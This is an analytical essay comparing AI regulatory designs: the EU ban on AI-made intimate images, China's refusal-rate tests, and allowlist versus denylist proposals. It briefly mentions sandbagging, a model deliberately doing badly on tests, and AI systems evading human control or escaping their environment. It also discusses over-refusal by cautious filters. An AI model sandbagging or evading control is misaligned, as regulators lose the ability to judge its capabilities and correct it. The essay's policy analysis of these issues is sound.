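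The amendment added two entries, one on intimate images of adults and one on child sexual abuse material. A simple ban on apps intended to undress people would have missed Grok, because the provider of a general-purpose image tool can reply that it never intended such pictures. Article 5 therefore bans a provider from supplying a system in either of two situations:

1. Generating the material is the system's intended purpose.
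2. Generating it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, users need no significant technical modification to achieve it, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The preamble of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) suggests safeguards, including filtering, training the model to refuse, and detecting abuse. Under it, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A ban in the terms of service, like xAI's on sexual images of children, would not be enough by itself.

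In Kaplow's terms, the new entry combines a rule with a standard. It defines the forbidden image in detail, including which parts of the body must be visible, but the phrase "reasonable and adequate" leaves regulators and courts to decide how hard a provider must try.

The detailed wording leaves things out, as any list does. The ban on images of adults covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoons, images made with the person's explicit consent, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Many of the Grok images that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis or underwear, so some of them would probably fall outside the ban. Parliament and the Council defend the narrow scope as a way to limit interference with free expression. That is a fair reason, but the narrow scope lets a provider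 comply with the ban and still upset many of the people it was meant to protect.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so accidental output doesn't violate it. The Act's duties for deployers also don't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image could be liable only under other laws, if any apply.

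Under the Act, a provider also risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if its filter misses too many forbidden images. The Act has no penalty for blocking lawful images, such as anatomical simulations for doctors. Because blocking them risks only annoying customers, a cautious provider will set its filter to block too much.

### China's statement of uses and list of 31 risks

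China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 10 requires a provider to disclose which users, occasions and uses its service is suitable for. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, a provider with a website should display this information prominently, such as on the home page.

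The statement has some effect on the provider's duties. If a service is for medical information, psychological counselling or critical infrastructure, for example, the standard calls for protective measures that suit the risk. The EU treats high-risk uses similarly, but in much more detail. The statement doesn't stop a user from asking a homework assistant for a recipe, and the Measures encourage the use of generative AI in every industry.

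What a service may not produce is on a denylist. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Example | Catch-all entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system | Other content prohibited by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity or age | Other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | Other commercial violations |
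| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Infringing privacy | Other legitimate rights |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | None |

Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, so the list forbids much more than it names. Several entries in the first group would cover political speech that is lawful in most democracies. But China's method of testing compliance could be used with a very different list.

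### A limit on both errors

Before registering a public service with the authorities, a provider must assess the service against the standard, either itself or through an outside firm. The provider must build three banks of test questions and draw samples from them.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the service produce acceptable content? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
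| Does it refuse what it must refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it must not refuse? | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual. Without it, a provider could pass by refusing everything that sounds political, much as the pharmacy could prevent every misuse of its assistant by switching it off.

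The permitted questions must cover subjects close to the forbidden ones, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health. The standard also tells providers to refuse questions that are clearly extreme or clearly meant to elicit illegal content and to answer all others normally, which makes this rule a denylist with an explicit default of answering.

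Equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of mistakes. If a service gets 100,000 permitted questions on these sensitive subjects and 1,000 forbidden ones, and only just meets both limits, it will refuse 5,000 permitted questions and answer 50 forbidden ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the 50 answers are, but the standard applies the same 95% threshold to insults about someone's age as to incitement to terrorism.

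A sample of 300 is also fairly small. A model whose true refusal rate for forbidden questions is 93%, which is below the limit, will still pass about one time in ten by chance. A provider that can choose when to test, and can test again, is more likely to pass.

The difficulty of the questions matters more. The largest Qwen-3 model that Lei and colleagues tested would have easily met a 95% limit on their plain off-topic questions but failed badly on the disguised ones. Because these questions were off-topic rather than harmful, the results don't indicate how Qwen-3 would do on the Chinese test. But they show how much a provider can influence its own result when it writes the questions.

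In 2025 China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November that year. It keeps the 31 risks and the two limits on refusals. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but a provider that must pass a safety assessment before launch has good reason to follow it.

The EU sets no equivalent numbers. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but lets each provider choose thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose. That is reasonable for a law covering everything from exam marking to border control, because no single figure would fit them all. However, two providers can test similar products to very different standards, and neither has to measure how often its product turns away legitimate users.

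### What happens when someone uses AI for something unlisted

| Rule | What the provider must state | Consequence of an unlisted use |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Intended purpose and instructions | The deployer may breach its duty to follow the instructions |
| EU, other AI systems | No general duty, but its materials determine the intended purpose | None, unless the new use is high-risk, which makes the deployer a provider |
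| EU, general-purpose models | Intended tasks and usage policies | None under the Act |
| China, public generative AI services | Suitable users, occasions and uses | None, unless the use is illegal |

Only the rule for high-risk systems does much to hold users to a list of permitted uses, and it applies to systems with a declared purpose. For general-purpose models, both laws require a statement of uses, but it doesn't have to be complete or narrow. A provider can meet the EU's requirement with a phrase as broad as "variety of natural language tasks".

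## Which kind of list could a bounded-operation law require?

A bounded-operation law would go further than the EU and Chinese rules by requiring developers to state limits on what their AI systems do and show that the systems stay within them. Several campaigners and researchers have proposed something like this, though most want to limit what systems can do rather than what people may use them for.

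### What a developer would have to specify

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, a plan for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for lawmakers, proposes an agency that would issue three kinds of licence: one for training a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, one for large data centres, and one for building an application on a licensed model. The agency would approve the third kind automatically unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities, so the pharmacy chain could get its licence without listing any purposes.

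The brief also has four prohibitions. Three cover superintelligence, AIs that escape their environment and AIs that improve other AIs. The fourth, "No Unbounded AIs", bars any system without a safety case, meaning robust arguments for why the AI won't use the "capabilities of concern". This rule combines an allowlist with a denylist. Like an allowlist, it forbids developing or deploying a system until someone has made the case for it, but that case only has to address a denylist of dangerous capabilities.

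Small changes in wording alter this default. ControlAI's British version bars systems for which a robust safety case "cannot be made", so a developer that has no safety case could argue that one could still be made. The American version says nobody should develop or deploy AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". Taken literally, that permits only systems for which no robust safety case can be made. This is surely a drafting error, but it would matter in a statute.

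In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would rely more on liability. Developers of the systems that worry him most, those combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody proved them at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by persuading an agency or accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or by showing that it used little computing power.

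Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its developer specifically designed and trained for "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations". A developer that claimed its system was narrow would presumably have to say what those tasks were, which comes close to an allowlist. But the claim is voluntary, and a developer that didn't want to write the list could use one of the other exemptions or accept the liability.

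Aguirre would also divide systems into tiers. A developer could train a system strong in only one of the three properties without permission, but would need advance approval of a safety plan for a system strong in all three. Training runs above 10²⁷ operations would be illegal until governments agreed to lift the cap. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as strong only in generality. Today's best agents would probably count as strong in all three.

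The fullest specification comes from Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025. A bounded AI could have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and within set limits there. Its specification would answer four questions:

- How large can the system's effects be inside the domain?
- Can people interrupt those effects in time?
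- How large can its effects be outside the domain?
- Can people interrupt those?

The essay's worked examples also list the capabilities each system needs and those it must not have. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs has to understand the scientific literature and design experiments. It must not be good at persuading people or able to copy itself to other computers, and a person or a conventional program must check each experiment before the assistant runs it. Mateusz suggests that governments could require such specifications for high-risk applications. That requirement would be a bounded-operation law.

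### Whether anyone could meet the requirements

A law can demand a safety case only if people know what a good one contains. *Safety Cases* (2024) points out that earlier proposals, including a California bill, left the required evidence vague, and it offers a framework for specifying it. International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* is more pessimistic, describing safe AI as an unsolved scientific problem that leaves developers with nothing to aim for yet. If that is right, nobody could write a robust case for a highly capable general model, and ControlAI's rule on unbounded AIs would ban all such models. ControlAI could fairly reply that models, like bridges, should not be used until engineers can show they are safe.

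Testing is a related difficulty. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces a critique that Gideon Daniel Giftson T wrote for a research sprint in June 2025. Giftson found that the plan had vague definitions, a weak technical basis for its policies on capabilities, and a licensing scheme that treated applicants unequally. A reviewer singled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This is a serious problem for any law about capabilities, because regulators learn what a system can do mainly by testing it. Giftson wanted a stricter plan, with a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, but he didn't think his recommendations would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

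Aguirre's definition of "narrow" has a different weakness. He gives image generators as an example of systems that lack strong generality, but an image generator's single task covers almost any picture, including the sexualised images that Grok's users made. His exemption makes more sense if the goal is to prevent loss of control of AI, which is his main concern, than if the goal is to prevent misuse.

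Mateusz's examples show how hard it is to separate good capabilities from bad ones. The programming agent must be able to write software but unable to introduce security flaws deliberately. Yet any programmer who can repair a flaw knows how to create one. The essay's computer assistant is hardly bounded, since its domain covers as much non-specialist computer work as the user wants.

Mateusz concedes much of this, and lists as an open question whether a zone of safe but valuable capabilities exists. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone yet knows how to build an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but can't reason about how to take over the world. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date, such as the observation that a leading model couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is still a good example of a narrow system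 with great scientific value.

ControlAI has since taken a different approach. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the British Parliament, defines the forbidden system by its capabilities. It covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. To allow enforcement before such a system appears, the bill also restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. Ministers could add skills if Parliament agreed.

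The bill doesn't make it an offence to operate without a safety case, so it relies on a denylist of capabilities. Part of the burden would still fall on developers, because a court would presume a substantial risk of creating superintelligence if a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. To account for this, the bill directs ministers to make developers manage general skills that carry over to the forbidden ones. It could therefore stop a company from improving a general-purpose model. It regulates the use of existing models much less, but it does criminalize having AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own.

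The bill is unlikely to pass. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

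### When to forbid what nobody listed

These proposals disagree about what to do with a system or a use that nobody has assessed. The earlier test for choosing between an allowlist and a denylist also works for a single use. If the use is harmful with probability p and then does harm H, and otherwise brings benefit B, lawmakers should forbid it when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

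pH > (1 − p)B

or, solving for p, when

p > B / (B + H)

With B set at 1, H is the size of the harm as a multiple of the benefit. The last column of the table gives how many consecutive harmless uses a regulator would need to be 95% confident that p was below the threshold.

| Harm H (with B = 1) | Forbid if p is above | Harmless uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 9% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
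| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

For cheating on homework, where H might be 10 or less, a regulator could find out fairly quickly whether permission should be the default. For help with a dangerous pathogen, it could never safely collect enough evidence by watching what happens. It would have to estimate p from arguments about who is likely to ask and what they could do with the answer, and experts disagree widely about both. An unlisted use also has no track record when someone first thinks of it.

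Estimates of H can be just as unreliable. If someone claims that a use might cause human extinction, H becomes so large that the formula forbids the use at almost any value of p. Such a claim needs its own evidence, because an imaginative person can connect nearly anything to a catastrophe.

The answer also depends on which uses the regulator groups together. Suppose that ten of 1,000 unlisted requests are about making pathogens more dangerous, and that 1% of the requests in each group are harmful, with H at 10,000 for pathogens and 10 for everything else. On average, allowing the ten pathogen requests loses 990, and allowing the other 990 requests gains 881. Allowing all 1,000 would lose 109, so a regulator that had to choose one default for all of them would forbid them. If it made a separate rule for pathogens, it could forbid those ten requests and keep the gain of 881.

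The calculation so far leaves out a third option, which is to review the use first. If a ban is worth nothing, a review that costs c and always gives the right answer is worth

(1 − p)B − c

Review is better than allowing everything when c is less than pH, and better than forbidding everything when c is less than (1 − p)B. With B at 1, H at 1,000 and c at 0.2, review is the best choice when p is between 0.02% and 80%. Without reviews, lawmakers would have to forbid everything with p above 0.1%, so reviews save many good uses here.

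Reviewers make mistakes. If they miss 5% of harmful uses in this example, a review still produces an average gain of 0.29 when p is 1%. When p is 2%, it produces an average loss of 0.22, and a ban would be better. The delay also matters. A security firm can easily wait two weeks for permission to do a year's work, but nobody would wait that long for an answer to one question.

The formula also assumes that a ban prevents the use. If people who mean harm can switch to a foreign or downloadable model, a ban prevents less harm than pH, while honest users still lose the benefit. The benefit lost by refusing can also be unusually large, as it is for the parent whose toddler has swallowed a battery, and an average value of B does not show such cases.

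### Four ways to write the law

The calculation favours different defaults for different fields, but a legislature also needs a rule that a regulator can enforce. There are four main candidates.

**A statutory denylist** would work like Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The regulator has to show that a supplier broke the rule, usually by testing the product or examining complaints. Developers can keep selling general-purpose models as long as they add safeguards. The weakness of a denylist is that new uses stay legal until lawmakers act. The EU took 11 months to add nudification.

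**A list of permitted tasks** requires the supplier to show that each task is safe before anyone can use the system for it. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a similar rule for the American government, which would make certain government uses of AI illegal by default. To get an exception, the president would have to send Congress a detailed plan for a particular deployment, including the authorised uses, authorised users and permitted modifications. Congress could then amend the plan and vote on it.

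That procedure is sensible for powerful government deployments, because there are few enough of them for a legislature to read each plan and the danger of abuse justifies the delay. It would be unworkable if applied to every product that a shop or school might build.

**A denylist with verified access** permits most uses but closes a few named fields, such as work on dangerous pathogens, to anyone without approval. Anthropic already does this for some cybersecurity work. In a statute, lawmakers would choose the fields and could let an independent body decide who qualifies, so a company's commercial interests would have less influence. The regulator would have to prove ordinary breaches, but anyone wanting to work in a closed field would have to prove who they were and what they were doing.

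Someone would have to keep the list of fields current. One way would be to use the process in ControlAI's bill, which lets ministers propose additions for Parliament to approve and is quicker than passing a new Act. A specialist regulator might do it better. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether Britain should create such a regulator soon or wait until safety standards are more mature, perhaps giving ministers interim powers.

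A law could require **stated operating conditions**, meaning that the supplier must say when and where a system may run and prove that it stays within those limits. The model is the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, which is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, in which the manufacturer intends the vehicle to drive itself.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, applies the idea to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It first allowed this only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare the conditions in which the system can operate and document why it is safe within them. An approval authority audits the evidence and has the car tested. The car must detect when it is about to leave the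 permitted conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop.

This is an allowlist, but its entries are conditions instead of tasks. A car can measure its speed and can usually tell whether it is on a motorway. The regulation doesn't restrict the purpose of a trip, so it allows someone to use the system even while driving home from a robbery.

Some conditions are just as easy to measure for an AI agent. The pharmacy could state that its agent opens only the record of the customer who has logged in, refunds no more than £20 and sends nothing to outside addresses. Ordinary software can enforce all three limits, and a regulator can check the logs. If the pharmacy added that the agent "answers only honest questions about medicines", there would be no way to measure whether it complied.

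The fallback needs as much thought as the conditions. A car that stops in its lane is not perfectly safe, and an assistant that stops answering can also do harm. The pharmacy's assistant could connect the customer to a pharmacist, just as a car hands control to the driver.

Researchers hope to extend this approach to less predictable systems. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would work out the real-world effects of an agent's actions and keep the agent within limits agreed for one application. It planned to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain. The method should work best where engineers can already describe the consequences mathematically, as they can for an electricity grid, but it is hard to see how anyone would do this for conversations about a cough.

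| Design | Who has to prove what | What a regulator can check | New uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory denylist | The regulator must show a breach | Safeguards and samples of output | Legal until lawmakers ban them | Stay available |
| Task list | The supplier must show that each task is safe | The list is easy to read, but borderline requests are hard to sort | Illegal until registered | Lose most of their uses, or register tasks too broad to limit them |
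| Denylist with verified access | The regulator must show ordinary breaches, and users must justify access to closed fields | Approval records, and whether unapproved testers get through | Legal outside the closed fields | Stay available, with some fields closed to most people |
| Operating conditions | The supplier must show that the system keeps to them | Logs, tests and the software that enforces the limits | Legal if they fit the conditions | Agents face real limits, but conversations hardly change |

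A legislature could reasonably apply both designs to an agent that handles money and conversations, because operating conditions limit what the agent can reach and a denylist limits what its model will help with.

### Two clauses and a pharmacy

Drafting the rules makes the differences clearer. A task-list clause might read:

> A supplier must register each task that its AI system may perform and show that the system performs it safely. The system must refuse every other task.

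The pharmacy chain could comply by registering the three lines of its allowlist, testing them on a few thousand questions and submitting the results. It would be sensible to add a fourth line about directing people to emergency help, since otherwise the assistant would have to turn away the parent with the battery. The assistant would refuse to write the fraudulent text message if it recognised the request as outside its tasks.

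The company that supplies the underlying model would have a much harder time. Its register would have to include every task that any customer needed. If the company had 100,000 business customers, each with three tasks of its own, the register would have 300,000 entries. At one working day per entry, testing them would take over 1,300 years of full-time work. AI could do much of this testing, but the regulator would then have to decide whether to trust it. The company would have a strong incentive to register broad entries such as "write", "explain" and "translate" instead, as Victorian companies did when they padded their objects clauses.

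Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the chain's registration cover the model its assistant runs on. The developer could then supply the model only to registered products, much as OpenAI did with GPT-3. This could work, but it would rule out general chatbots for the public. It would also rule out open-weight models, since nobody can make a model refuse unregistered tasks once users can download and modify it.

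A clause for a denylist with verified access might read:

> A supplier may offer an AI system for any use, but must take adequate measures to prevent the uses listed in Schedule 1. In the fields listed in Schedule 2, the system may assist only users whom an approved body has verified, and only for the purposes that body has approved.

Suppose Schedule 1 includes fraud and Schedule 2 includes making pathogens more dangerous. The table shows how both clauses would treat four requests if the systems recognised each request correctly.

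| Request | Pharmacy, task list | General model, task list | Pharmacy, denylist with verified access | General model, denylist with verified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My toddler has swallowed a battery | Refuse, unless the chain registered emergencies | Help only if the developer registered first aid | Help | Help |
| Write a text message that impersonates this pharmacy | Refuse | Help if the developer registered "write messages" | Refuse | Refuse |
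| Solve this algebra problem | Refuse | Help only if the developer registered tutoring | Help, unless the chain's own rules forbid it | Help |
| Make this flu virus spread more easily | Refuse | Refuse, unless the developer registered it | Refuse, since the chain has no verified users | Help only a verified researcher with approval for this work |

The second clause would require very little of the pharmacy. It could still choose to limit its assistant to three lines, but the law wouldn't require it to. The developer of the general model would have to block fraud and run or join a verification scheme for virologists, but could otherwise carry on as before.

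The clause still handles new kinds of harm poorly, as denylists usually do, and lawyers will argue over what counts as "adequate measures". A stricter wording that required suppliers to prevent the listed uses altogether would be easier to understand but impossible to obey, because no filter catches everything.

People would also argue about the boundary of a closed field. A nurse who asks how flu spreads needs no approval, and a researcher who wants to alter the virus clearly does, but a student might start by asking how flu spreads and end by asking how to alter it. Still, lawmakers would have to settle such boundaries for only a few fields, whereas a task list requires them for everything people do.

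### Whether a task list is a ban

Developers could object that a task list would amount to a ban on general-purpose models. By definition, a general-purpose model can perform tasks its developer didn't plan for, and the draft clause requires the model to refuse those tasks. A developer could comply only by selling a product that was no longer general-purpose, or by registering tasks so broad that the list had almost no effect.

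This argument is right about the clause as drafted, but it omits an intermediate option. A developer could register several thousand well-tested tasks and sell an assistant that did all of them. Many people would find it useful, but it could never help with something its developer hadn't thought of, and people would have to wait for each new use until someone judged it worth the cost of testing.

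Some supporters of restriction would accept the objection and reply that this is the aim. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time, so developers may have to hold back capabilities until it catches up. Its author works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Aguirre adds that people could get most of what they want from AI through powerful tools that lack the dangerous combination of properties. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre hopes that heavy liability will lead companies not to build full artificial general intelligence until they can make it trustworthy and controllable. On this view, losing some convenient uses is a minor sacrifice.

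The reply is consistent, and anyone who thinks the next few generations of models could be catastrophic has good reason to make it. But a task list is a poor way to achieve what these supporters want. Aguirre would let a company train a model like GPT-4 without approval, because he thinks governments should manage the general systems that already exist and prohibit only the most dangerous ones. A task list would prevent that model from helping with a wedding speech unless someone had registered speechwriting as a task.

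A task list also gives too little protection against superintelligence. A model that refuses unregistered tasks can still perform them if someone tricks it or steals its weights, and a system capable of evading human control might ignore the list. This is why ControlAI, Aguirre and Mateusz all want limits on capabilities.

A legislature that wants a ban can write one directly. Aguirre argues that definitions of prohibited development should be as precise as possible and that governments must be able to verify compliance. He therefore proposes caps on computing power, because inspectors can count operations far more reliably than tasks. He concedes that computing power is only a rough proxy for capability and that better algorithms might require lowering the cap over time. A cap would still leave people free to use existing models as they liked, and the politicians voting for it would know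 they were voting for a ban.
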